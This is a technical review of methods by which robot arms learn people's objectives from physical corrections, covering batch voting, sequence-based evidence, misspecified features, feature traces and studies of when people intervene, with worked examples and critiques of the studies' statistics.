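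A single wrong push does limited harm to the filter. If nine pushes indicate the right count of 0.55 and one indicates 0.25, the weight is 0.24, and ninety more good pushes bring it to 0.294. In the binary search, if the person pushes up instead of down when the guess is 0.25, the robot keeps the range from 0 to 0.25. Later correct pushes move the guess closer to 0.25, but it can never reach the correct weight of 0.30. The check for an unsuitable range wouldn't catch this, because it detects a guess stuck at the edge of the original range, and 0.25 is well inside that range.

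### Voting before cutting

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, addresses this weakness by collecting answers in batches and taking a vote within each batch. The answers are choices between two robot motions rather than pushes, but each one cuts the space of possible rewards in much the same way. The designer sets the largest share of each batch that might be wrong. With batches of ten and a share of 20%, the robot keeps every reward that agrees with at least eight answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot always keeps the true reward if no batch contains more wrong answers than the designer allowed for, whereas without voting a single wrong answer removes it.

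They tested this with simulated people. On a walking task where the true reward allowed a score of 473, voting scored 417 when 30% of the answers were wrong, and a standard preference-learning method scored 277. With no wrong answers, the two were close, at 459 and 444. In these main tests, the designer set the assumed error rate to the true one. Setting it at 30% when the true rate was 20% did little harm, but setting it at zero hurt performance badly.

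Real mistakes aren't spread evenly over batches. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten will contain three or more errors, and any such batch rules out the true reward. Allowing for more errors per batch reduces this risk, but each batch then rules out fewer candidate rewards. Waiting for ten pushes before updating would also be too slow for a robot that must improve during a 15-second trip, so voting seems better suited to learning between trips.

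Another way to avoid permanent mistakes is to make a contradictory correction unlikely instead of impossible. Wang and Fitzgerald's 2026 method does this by treating the corrected motion as preferable to the one it replaced, with a probability that depends on how much better it is:

P(corrected preferred to planned) = F((V_corrected − V_planned) / σ)

V is the learned value of each motion, F is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the assumed noise. If the difference in value equals σ, people correct in the right direction 84% of the time and in the wrong direction 16%. If two possible goals rank the motions in opposite order, each with a difference of σ, each correction changes the odds between them by a factor of about 5, so one good correction cancels one bad one.

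Wang and Fitzgerald tested their approach on 876 corrections from 120 people and found these comparisons particularly useful for inferring which goal a person had in mind. Unlike the batch-voting study, they did not vary the rate of mistakes, so it is unclear how many wrong corrections the method can tolerate. That number depends partly on σ. If the designer sets σ too low, a contradictory correction becomes so improbable that it acts almost like a hard cut.

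## Learning from a sequence of corrections

A push that makes the task worse may be the first half of a two-push correction rather than a mistake. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag between them. The arms are heading for a wet part of the table, and the person wants the bag on the other side, clear of a hat and some cabinets, with the groceries intact. She can attend to only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet area changes the distance between the arms, which squeezes or stretches the bag. She then pushes the second arm in the same direction, and the bag regains its shape.

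Earlier methods that learn during the task treat pushes as independent and multiply their probabilities. With the grocery bag, this can make the robot learn the wrong objective.

### How two sensible pushes teach the wrong objective

Suppose the robot is choosing between two objectives and initially assigns them equal probability. Under the careful objective, the reward is the bag's progress towards the right place minus four times its distortion. Under the careless objective, the reward is progress alone. The table uses invented numbers.

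| Path | Progress | Distortion | Careful reward | Careless reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first push | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| After the second push | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each push also subtracts 1 point for the person's effort. At each of two moments, she can push or leave the robot alone. If her choice scores x points less than the better option, the robot gives it a likelihood of e^(−x). This is the noisily rational model with the sum over all options replaced by the term for the best option.

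For a careful person, the first push scores −2 after effort, 2 points below leaving the robot alone, so its likelihood is 0.14. For a careless person, the push is the better option, with a likelihood of 1. The second push is the better option for a careful person, so its likelihood is 1, but a careless person would score one point more by not pushing, so for her the likelihood is 0.37. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two pushes gives 0.14 for the careful objective and 0.37 for the careless one. Even though the person's second push protected the bag, the robot now puts the chance that she cares about it at only 27%.

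The second push can't make up for the first because no push can have a likelihood above 1. Repairing the bag is exactly what a careful person would do, but that only keeps the likelihood of the careful objective from falling further.

The all-at-once rule fails differently. If the robot doesn't replan between the pushes, the first push raises the weight on distortion and the second lowers it by the same amount, so the robot learns where to take the bag but nothing about its shape. If the robot does replan, its new plan may include squeezing the bag.

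### Scoring the whole sequence

Li and colleagues score all the corrections together. They first build a chain of trajectories, starting from the robot's initial plan and using the path-bending formula from earlier:

ξ_i = ξ_(i−1) + μA⁻¹a_i

Here a_i is the person's i-th correction and ξ_i is the path after that correction. For K corrections, the score, which they call the accumulated evidence, is

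D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−i) R(ξ_i; θ) − λ Σ ‖a_i‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of all the paths along the way. The discount δ lies between 0 and 1, so the latest path counts in full and earlier ones count less. The second sum is the person's total effort, weighted by λ.

The two terms express two assumptions about people. The first is that people care about what happens during the corrections as well as at the end, so they wouldn't crush the bag to avoid an extra push. The second is that people push only for a reason, so an objective is less plausible if it would make some of the corrections pointless.

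The robot can't simply choose the objective with the highest score. With δ = 0.5, the two pushes on the grocery bag score 0.5 under the careful objective and 2.5 under the careless one. The careless objective scores higher because it is easier to please, whatever the person does. The robot therefore has to compare her score with what she could have achieved under the same objective. The exact comparison requires an integral over every possible sequence of corrections. Li and colleagues approximate it with the score of the best sequence, D*:

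P(corrections | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Her two pushes | 0.5 × (−1) + 3 − 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 3 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Best possible sequence | 0.5 (both pushes) | 3.5 (first push only) |
| Likelihood | 1 | 0.37 |

The robot now gives the careful objective a probability of 73%. A careful person has no better way to move the bag than to squeeze it briefly and then correct the squeeze, so the squeeze is no longer evidence that she is careless. A careless person would have stopped after the first push.

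The approximation changes the result little here, since adding up all four combinations of pushing and leaving alone gives 72%. The approximation also avoids the 2017 update's problem of evidence that never weakens, because an objective that fully explains the corrections has a likelihood of 1, which can't go any higher.

### Finding the best sequence before the task

To find D*, the robot has to work out when and how an ideal person would push. The times are discrete and the forces are continuous, so a standard gradient method can't choose both. Li and colleagues sample a set of K correction times at random, use a gradient-based optimiser to find the best forces at those times, and record the score. They repeat this with times they haven't tried yet and keep the highest score.

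The number of possible timings grows quickly with the number of corrections. In a task with 50 timesteps, there are 19,600 ways to place three corrections and about 2.1 million ways to place five, so a random search may miss the best sequence for an objective. If it does, D* is too low, and the person's corrections look closer to ideal under that objective than they were. The objective can then gain probability just because of the search error.

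This search would take too long while someone is holding the arm, so the robot can do it beforehand and store a library of D* values. This is possible because D* depends on the initial plan, the candidate objective, the number of corrections and the designer's settings, all of which the robot has before anyone touches it. During the task, it only has to bend the path with each new correction, compute D for each candidate and subtract the stored value. It then updates its probabilities and replans.

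The library needs an entry for every combination of candidate objective and number of corrections, and each entry requires one search. Three candidates and up to five corrections require 15 searches. An objective with four weights, each with ten possible values, gives 10,000 candidates and requires 50,000 searches for the same five corrections. The stored values also depend on the initial plan, so a different starting position or a moved obstacle can require a new library.

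### Tests in a browser and on two arms

Li and colleagues tested their method against one that treated corrections as independent and another that compared only the final corrected path with the initial plan, which meant waiting until the task was over. In both experiments, the researchers chose the preferred objective from a short list, explained its priorities to participants and showed them a good trajectory. They asked participants to get the robots as close to ideal behaviour as possible with the least effort.

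In the first experiment, 15 people used arrow keys in a web browser to steer simulated robots away from a wrong goal. The objective also covered a danger zone, the distance travelled and, when there were two robots, keeping them in formation. Participants could correct only one robot at a time. The sequence method was the most accurate with both one and two robots. The final-path method did about as well with one robot, because people could correct the path almost completely, but its accuracy dropped significantly with two.

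The second experiment used the grocery bag and two Franka Panda arms. Nine people each provided five episodes of corrections, and each method had to pick the right objective from three candidates.

| Method | Accuracy | Episodes correct, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.2% | 37 |
| Final path only | 53.3% | 24 |
| Independent corrections | 31.1% | 14 |

The independent method did no better than chance, since guessing would be right in a third of the episodes, or 15. Its errors don't seem to come from a lack of information, because in some cases it gave the right objective a high probability at first and then lowered it as more corrections arrived. Li and colleagues explain this the same way as in the worked example, where the method treated the first push as evidence that the bag's shape didn't matter.

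The final-path method needs a different explanation, because it would also reach 73% in the worked example, where the second push repairs the bag completely. Participants using the real arms couldn't redirect the bag and keep its shape throughout, so their final path had some stretches where the bag was in the right place and others where it was the right shape. Looking at the whole sequence of corrections therefore helps most when people can't fully fix the robot's path.

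The gap between the sequence and independent methods is large enough to be convincing even with nine participants, though the sequence method's accuracy varied a lot between them, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The instructions also favoured the sequence method, because participants had to improve the robots' behaviour with as little effort as possible, which is close to what the accumulated-evidence score assumes. People at home may push more than necessary or give up halfway. Li and colleagues measured how often each method identified the objective, so the results don't show whether people would need fewer pushes with a robot that used the sequence method.

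### Settings and assumptions that could mislead the robot

The designer sets δ and λ by hand, and the robot's conclusion can depend on them. In the worked example, a careless person would skip the second push only because effort is penalized. Without that penalty, both objectives would explain the pushes perfectly, and the probability of the careful objective would stay at 50%. If the penalty were 3 points per push instead of 1, that probability would fall to 38%, because a careful person should then have left the robot alone. The discount δ makes no difference here. It would matter more if the bag stayed squeezed through several pushes, since a δ near 1 would count each of those bad paths almost in full.

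The robot also can't predict whether a second push will repair the side effects of the first. After the first push alone, the sequence method and the independent method both give the careful objective a probability of 12%. Only the sequence method recovers after the second push. If the robot replans between the two pushes, it briefly acts on the wrong objective, possibly for long enough to crush the bag. This may be rarer in practice than in the example. When Li and colleagues averaged over participants in their tests on real arms, the right objective had the highest probability throughout. A robot could also wait briefly before acting on a push that made something else worse.

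Replanning creates another difficulty. As written, the formula for ξ_i starts from the initial plan and adds each correction to the path left by the previous ones. But the robot follows a new plan after each update, and the person's next push responds to that plan. The more the robot learns during the task, the less the modeled trajectories resemble what the person saw.

Choosing among three objectives is much easier than learning continuous weights. With three candidates, the robot only has to find the one that fits best, even if none fits well. If a person's wishes fell between two candidates, the robot would still choose one or the other.

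### Continuous weights

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, removed the fixed list of candidates. For linked corrections they used a similar score, without the discount:

D(θ) = Σ (R(ξ_i; θ) − ‖ξ_i − ξ_(i−1)‖²)

Their robot searches continuous weights with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method that visits probable values more often than improbable ones. At each step it proposes new weights θ′ near the current θ and either accepts or rejects them. This decision normally requires the normaliser for both θ and θ′, the integral that Li and colleagues replaced with D*.

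Hoegerman and Losey avoided computing it with a technique from statistics called double Metropolis–Hastings. For each proposal, the robot invents a sequence of corrections that a person with weights θ′ might give. With D for the score of the real corrections and D′ for the score of the invented ones, and with all weights equally likely beforehand, it accepts θ′ with probability

min{1, exp β[(D(θ′) − D(θ)) − (D′(θ′) − D′(θ))]}

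where β is how consistent the robot assumes people to be. The normalisers cancel. The robot tends to accept the new weights if they improve the score of the real corrections more than that of the invented ones. The invented sequence serves the same purpose as the best sequence in Li and colleagues' method, because it stops an objective from winning just by giving high scores to everything.

In a user study, ten people physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks: pushing an object, pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, and offering someone coffee. Each task had three or four features, and participants taught the robot three different sets of feature weights per task. Treating the corrections as linked gave more accurate weights than treating them as independent. Hoegerman and Losey report p < 0.001, but their test statistic, F(1, 29) = 10.1, corresponds to about 0.004. The effect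 is still clear, but they seem to have counted each person's three tasks as separate observations, since the test has 29 degrees of freedom.

This study used only one arm, so corrections can be linked on one-armed robots too. With the grocery bag, a person can foresee that the first push will need a second, whereas Hoegerman and Losey's participants often seemed to be fixing something that had gone wrong in their previous correction. In both cases, the later push is hard to interpret without the earlier one. But D* assumes that the person has planned the best possible sequence, which someone repairing an accident hasn't done.

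Hoegerman and Losey's analysis also shows that Li and colleagues' approximation, which replaces the normaliser with the best score, becomes exact as people become perfectly consistent. Averaging over sampled trajectories works better for erratic people. Among the methods that treated corrections as linked, double Metropolis–Hastings gave lower error and regret than either approximation. However, it has to generate artificial corrections for every proposal. Hoegerman and Losey used it on recorded corrections and did not show that it is fast enough to update a robot while someone is pushing it.

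Several other recent methods treat corrections separately. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a neural network as the reward function and adds a separate penalty for each correction the network fails to explain. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) uses changes in force over time, but only within a single brief push, which its network classifies as an instruction to guide, yield, slow, stop or switch target. Wang and Fitzgerald also use the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, but their model still sums the evidence from separate comparisons. A robot that assumes every corrected path is better than the plan it replaced would conclude from the first push on the grocery bag that the person preferred the bag squeezed.

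## Corrections the robot's objectives cannot explain

The methods so far all choose among objectives that the robot can already represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which none of those objectives is right. A person pushes a robot arm away because it is passing too close to her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table, and her push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table. So the robot learns to carry things lower, which she never wanted, and it may pass just as close to her on the next trip.

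Researchers call it misspecification when none of the objectives the robot can represent matches what the person wants. Adding features makes this rarer, but Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will eventually fail to account for the reason behind some human action.

### Why tracking uncertainty does not help

A robot that keeps a probability for every objective, rather than a single best guess, can still become more confident in an objective that explains a correction poorly. Suppose it starts with even odds between "carry the mug low" and "keep away from the laptop". The push away from the person's body is very unlikely under both, with a likelihood of 0.002 under the first and 0.001 under the second. Bayes' rule divides each number by their sum, so the robot now assigns the first a probability of 67%. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 would have given the same answer, because the result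 depends on the ratio between the likelihoods and not on how low they both are.

More pushes make this worse. After ten like the first, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the robot assigns 99.9% probability to an objective the person never had in mind. The Kalman filter has a similar weakness, because its uncertainty about the table is the same after ten pushes away from her body as after ten pushes towards the table.

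### Comparing a push with the easiest alternative

Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses a number that most methods hold fixed. The noisily rational model can include a coefficient β for how consistently people act on their preferences:

P(u_h | θ, β) ∝ exp(β [θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²])

The person pushes at random when β is zero and always gives the best push for her objective when β is very large. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the push and treat it as the robot's confidence that it has the right features. If the robot has those features, some set of weights makes the push look sensible, and a high β fits. Otherwise, the push looks poor under every set of weights, and only a low β fits. At β = 0, the push gives no evidence about θ, so the robot's beliefs don't change.

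Estimating β and θ together is too slow during a task. The researchers therefore assume that the person first decides how she wants the features to change and then chooses a push that achieves it. The robot computes u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature counts, and compares it with the real one:

β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push, and the bracketed term is the effort she wasted if she cared only about those features. The formula gives the value of β that makes her push most likely.

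The robot then scales its usual update by a factor w between 0 and 1:

θ_new = θ_old + α w ΔΦ, where w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(explained | β̂) · exp(θ_new·ΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(unexplained | β̂) · (ν/π)^(d/2) · exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

ΔΦ is the change in feature counts, and d is the number of features. Γ₁ measures how well the push fits an objective the robot can represent. Γ₀ measures how well it fits the alternative, in which the features changed only as a side effect and the changes scatter randomly around zero. The designer sets ν, which controls the width of that scatter. If ν is far too large or far too small, Γ₀ vanishes and the robot learns from every push. To get the two probabilities, the researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded the typical values of β̂ when the robot had the right feature and when it didn't.

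The table applies this to two invented pushes. Only downward force changes the mug's closeness to the table, and each unit changes it by 0.05. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is one divided by the wasted effort. The learning rate α is 2, and w is assumed to be 0.9 for the first push and 0.1 for the second.

| Reason for the push | Down | Sideways | Easiest push | β̂ | Usual update | Scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
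| Mug is too high | 3 | 0.5 | 3 down | 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Arm is too close to her | 1 | 3 | 1 down | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The robot learns almost as much as usual from the first push and almost nothing from the second.

β̂ depends on how hard the person pushes as well as on the direction. A gentle version of the second push, 0.1 down and 0.3 sideways, wastes so little effort in absolute terms that β̂ is 11, higher than for the firm, nearly perfect push in the first row. A gentle push also changes the weights very little, which limits the harm, but someone who keeps pushing this way could still cause many small wrong updates.

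Bobu and colleagues compute β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident. This should also reduce the unintended learning in earlier examples, since a hard downward push takes more effort than is needed to tilt a cup. But if a person deliberately lowers a mug and moves it away from a laptop in one push, the same formula treats the push as more effort than either change needed, even if the robot has both features.

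### Tests with recorded pushes and a learning arm

To test the measure, the researchers had 12 people push a JACO arm to change its height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn. Afterwards, the researchers computed β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

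Confidence was higher on average when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017, although the test treats more than 500 measurements from 12 people as largely independent). The values clustered near zero without the feature but ranged widely with it, because some people pushed more accurately than others. Pushes the robot could not explain still changed its other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something wrong from these.

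Another 12 people then corrected a robot arm that learned as it moved. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the necessary feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants worked with both a robot that scaled its updates and one that always made the full update.

When the feature was missing, the robot that scaled its updates had lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two robots' regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). The full update can go wrong when, for example, someone tries to straighten a cup held by a robot whose only relevant feature is distance from the table. Her pushes keep changing the weight on that distance, and the arm's path oscillates.

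Participants agreed that the cautious robot did less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at understanding how they wanted the task done or at doing it that way. This is unsurprising, because neither robot could learn a feature it didn't have. The lower regret must have come mostly from not changing the rest of the motion.

### A clumsy person or a missing feature

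A low β̂ means only that a push seemed to take more effort than necessary. The robot's objectives may lack a feature the person cares about, or the person may have pushed badly. In their 2020 extension of the work, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a wrong set of objectives from a wrong model of how people behave.

The idea was also applied to demonstrations, and the results include an error in each direction. In one task, 12 people showed the robot how to carry a cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the ideal motion was to drop to table height immediately and slide across. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural. The robot therefore interpreted their demonstrations as noisy, even though it had the feature they were demonstrating. A single demonstration left several objectives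 plausible, and the robot identified the right one only after pooling all 12.

In another task, people kept the cup away from their bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop. When given such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

The earlier television example is harder still. Someone who pushes the arm straight down because it is blocking her view is also using the least effort needed to bring it closer to the table. β̂ is therefore as high as it can be, and the robot makes the full update to the wrong weight.

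Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots get richer sets of objectives, because nearly any single correction will fit one of them. Only many varied corrections can show that no single objective fits them all. In the television example, the person might press the arm down every evening and lift it back up every morning, which no fixed weight on closeness can explain. But β̂ is estimated from one push at a time, so it would stay high throughout.

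Confusing clumsiness with a missing feature does little damage if the robot only learns less from the correction, which is also a reasonable response to a clumsy push. The confusion matters more if the robot interrupts the task to ask the person to teach it something new.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

One push is too little data to learn a feature from. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot therefore asks for feature traces whenever β̂ falls below a threshold. A feature trace is a movement along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in several directions and from several heights. Unlike a demonstration, a trace doesn't show how to do the task, and the person deliberately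 starts it somewhere the arm should not be.

People are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences, so the method relies mainly on the order of the positions in each trace. A neural network gives every state s a feature value φ(s), and the probability that s has a higher value than s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training raises this probability for every pair of states in which s came before s′ in the same trace. A trace of 31 states contains 465 such pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650 comparisons from a few minutes of moving the arm.

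The order within each trace is not enough on its own. A network could assign values falling from 10 to 9 along one trace and from 1 to 0 along another. Every pair would be in the right order, yet two positions directly above the laptop would have very different values. Training therefore also pulls the probability towards one half for each pair of starting points and each pair of end points, which adds another 90 pairs for ten traces. The full loss is

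L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − η Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs, the second covers the pairs that should be equal, and η sets the balance between them. If the person can't start where the feature is strongest, she can say roughly how strong it is at each end of the trace.

The traces define the feature but don't show whether the person wants more or less of it. To find out, the robot returns to the push that made it ask. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, calculates how the push changed the feature's value, and applies the one-at-a-time update. Pushing the arm away from the laptop lowered the value, so the weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path around the laptop.

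### How many traces the robot needs

The researchers first gave the traces themselves, on a real JACO arm. They then measured each learned feature at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the network to learn distance from the table or from a laptop. After ten traces, it had learned only the general shape of a feature that penalised passing between two objects.

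The network's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects. When it also received the orientation of the robot's hand, it learned accidental correlations between positions and orientations. The researchers avoided this by training each feature on only positions or only orientations, but in a home nobody would be there to choose between them.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) next tested whether a learned feature leads to a better objective. It compared a robot that had two features and was taught a missing third with a larger network that learned the reward from complete demonstrations. The robot came closer to the true reward for every amount of data and produced better paths. The comparison was fairly generous to the larger network, which also received the two known features and learned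 from demonstrations containing about twice as many states as the traces used to teach the feature.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features, with ten traces each, in a simulator because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Their features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.096), though a study this small could miss a real difference. When the robot lacked only one feature, the participants' features still produced better objectives than expert demonstrations did. The researchers supplied the pushes that set the weights, so the study did not test whether ordinary people could teach the robot a complete objective.

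The 2022 article adds a harder case in which the robot starts with no features. When experts taught the features, the method again did better than learning everything from demonstrations, at least for objectives that combined two or three features. It had no reliable advantage when the study participants taught them. Bobu and colleagues suspect the cause was the simulator, where participants had to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, which several of them complained about. Errors in several learned features may also add up. If so, traces are better suited to adding a missing feature to a good list than to building the whole list.

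Participants also knew what to teach, because the researchers described each feature and showed it to them beforehand. Someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away presumably knows what bothered her, but she may not know how to trace it. It is easy to see where a trace for "too close to the laptop" should start and end, but much less clear for a feature like comfort, which Bobu and colleagues say people might be unable to teach this way.

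### Ignoring the push or asking about it

Ignoring an unexplained push protects the rest of the objective, but the arm then behaves much like a compliant arm that never learns. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one assisting a person nearby could dismiss the push. Dismissing it seems hard to justify unless the robot also tells the person, who otherwise can't know that pushing harder won't help.

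Asking for traces gives her a way to be understood, but it takes much longer than a 15-second trip, so it loses the main advantage of learning during the task. It also means that false alarms waste a lot of her time. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pushes concern a missing feature, and that the robot flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It will then ask for traces 26 times, 18 of them unnecessarily. The studies did not measure how often a real robot would ask unnecessarily. The robot could probably avoid many false alarms by waiting for two or three unexplained pushes in the same place, because clumsy pushes should vary more than pushes with a consistent purpose.

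The robot could also respond to the push without learning from it, by bending its current path as path deformation does and leaving its weights unchanged. The person would get the motion she wanted on this trip, and the robot would not apply a wrong lesson on the next one. Bobu and colleagues did not test this combination. It would only be a stopgap until the robot could find out what she meant.

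### Naming the missing feature in words

It may be quicker for the person to say what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that starts from typed corrections instead of pushes. A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If they don't, the model proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it.

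FLEX can then broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. Removal matters because corrections are easier to misread when the list of features is long. In simulated sequences of five corrections, FLEX learned the right objective after one or two and kept it, while a method that could only add features got worse as the corrections accumulated.

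Dividing the work into separate edits also helped. In a simple navigation task that needed one new feature, FLEX scored 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The same language model scored 0.64 when it had to rewrite the whole list at once.

Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX better than the add-only method at understanding their intent (p = 0.006), but did not rate it significantly easier to use. When the researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm, FLEX again recovered the right objective.

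A language model could easily guess the preferences used in the tests: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from tissues and a bowling ball away from a wineglass. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* states that its method, FLEX, fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a designer is most likely to have left out. FLEX also uses the person's words only to choose features. If she types "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further" and relies on demonstrations to set the weight.

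A push could supply that missing information about distance, but the recent systems that use pushes don't add features. Abi Nader and colleagues' method uses a fixed list of features, as does Merker and colleagues' method for demonstrations. Song and colleagues mention other recent work that uses physical corrections to refine a language model's reasoning about a task. They say such systems often treat a correction as a reason to adjust the goal.

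An obvious next step would be for the robot to ask "why?" after a wasteful push and have a language model turn the answer into a feature. The person would then not have to give ten traces. This would not help in the television example, because that push wastes no effort and the robot would have no reason to ask. The person would have to explain it without being prompted.

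## When people intervene: the Yale pick-and-place studies

The methods so far learn from the moment a person touches the robot. They say much less about why she chose that moment, or why she left the robot alone until then. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested three assumptions that such methods make about her decision:

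- She corrects the robot only when it has departed far enough from what the task requires.
- She can tell whether a correction is needed, so leaving the robot alone amounts to approval.
- She trades precision against effort, and accepts a less exact result if it saves her some pushing.

Losey and colleagues rely on versions of the first and last, but their online method doesn't treat a lack of correction as approval, because it leaves the weights unchanged when no one pushes the robot.

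Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, do treat it that way. In their example, an expert watches a self-driving rally car and takes the wheel when it starts to skid. The car learns a cost for each action in each situation. The cost must stay below a threshold while the expert leaves the car alone and rise above it just before she takes over. With this extra information, a car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. Spencer and colleagues left the effect of trust on the expert's decisions to future work.

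### Sixty people and two success rates

Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a Kinova arm as it put coloured blocks into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 trials and could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers analysed only the first correction in each trial.

Half the participants worked with a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials if left alone. For the other half, it would have succeeded in only 25%. In half of the planned failures, the robot would put the block in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it would miss the holes entirely.

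The researchers also varied legibility, which is how early an observer can tell where the robot is going. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path towards the chosen hole, and illegible motion started towards holes the robot did not plan to visit. This made six conditions with ten people in each.

People stepped in earlier with the competent robot than with the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and step in later. When the motion was legible, they corrected the competent robot after an average of 13.6 seconds, with 16% of its path remaining, and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds, with 4% remaining. The pattern was similar for predictable motion. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

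They also found that the competent robot had strayed less from the correct goal when people corrected it. This is weaker evidence that people held it to a higher standard, because some of those corrections were needless. A robot already heading for the right hole has strayed very little, however strict its supervisor is. The timing tests also treat 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which the researchers acknowledge may make the results look more certain than they are.

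### Needless and missed corrections

People needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's (p = 0.017). They did not correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's (p < 0.0001). Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse in both cases. Legibility had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

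The number of corrections supports the result on needless corrections. The 30 people who supervised the competent robot saw 480 planned failures but made 539 first corrections, so at least 59 of these were needless.

The result on missed corrections doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. The incompetent robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. At the published rates, people should have corrected it about 1,287 times, but the paper lists 1,411 corrections. If people had missed 2.8% of the robot's failures, the rate published for the competent robot, the total would be about 1,409.

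The paper also gives the share of untouched trials that were failures, and this can be checked against the other rates.

| Share of untouched trials that were failures | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Calculated from the published mistake rates | 1% | 26% |
| Calculated with the two missed-correction rates swapped | 4% | 8% |

The last row nearly matches the published row with its columns reversed, so the paper may have swapped the two robots' figures. If so, people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted, and only the result on needless corrections was a surprise. Checking the raw data would settle the question, but until then, the claim that people withhold needed corrections from an incompetent robot is doubtful.

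### Effort and precision

Wang and colleagues measured precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle at the end of a correction, and effort by a combination of how hard and how long the person pushed. Precision rose with effort in all six conditions, which they take as support for the assumed trade-off.

Effort and precision were very weakly related. For the incompetent robot, the rank correlations were 0.18 with predictable motion, 0.17 with illegible motion and 0.01 with legible motion. For the competent robot, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. Only the two largest are clearly different from zero, and even at 0.18, effort accounts for only about 3% of the variation in precision ranks. The researchers highlight the difference between legible and predictable motion for the incompetent robot (p = 0.0075), but it would not be statistically significant after a standard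 correction for all eleven comparisons they list.

A weak link matters little for the all-at-once rule, because the effort penalty drops out of its update. It matters more for methods that use wasted effort as evidence, such as Bobu and colleagues' test for a missing feature, but the study doesn't test those methods directly. People who push longer may simply be more careful, and the correlation can't show whether any one person gave up precision to save effort.

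### A robot that only seemed to learn

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections in real time, and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot followed preset paths and learned nothing. Everyone received the full payment, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

The promised bonus gave participants a reason to pay attention, so people supervising robots at home may miss more. The deception also makes it hard to say what "incompetent" meant to the participants. Someone supervising the weaker robot might correct it more than 40 times and see no improvement. If she became more tolerant, she may have been reacting to its poor record or to its apparent inability to learn.

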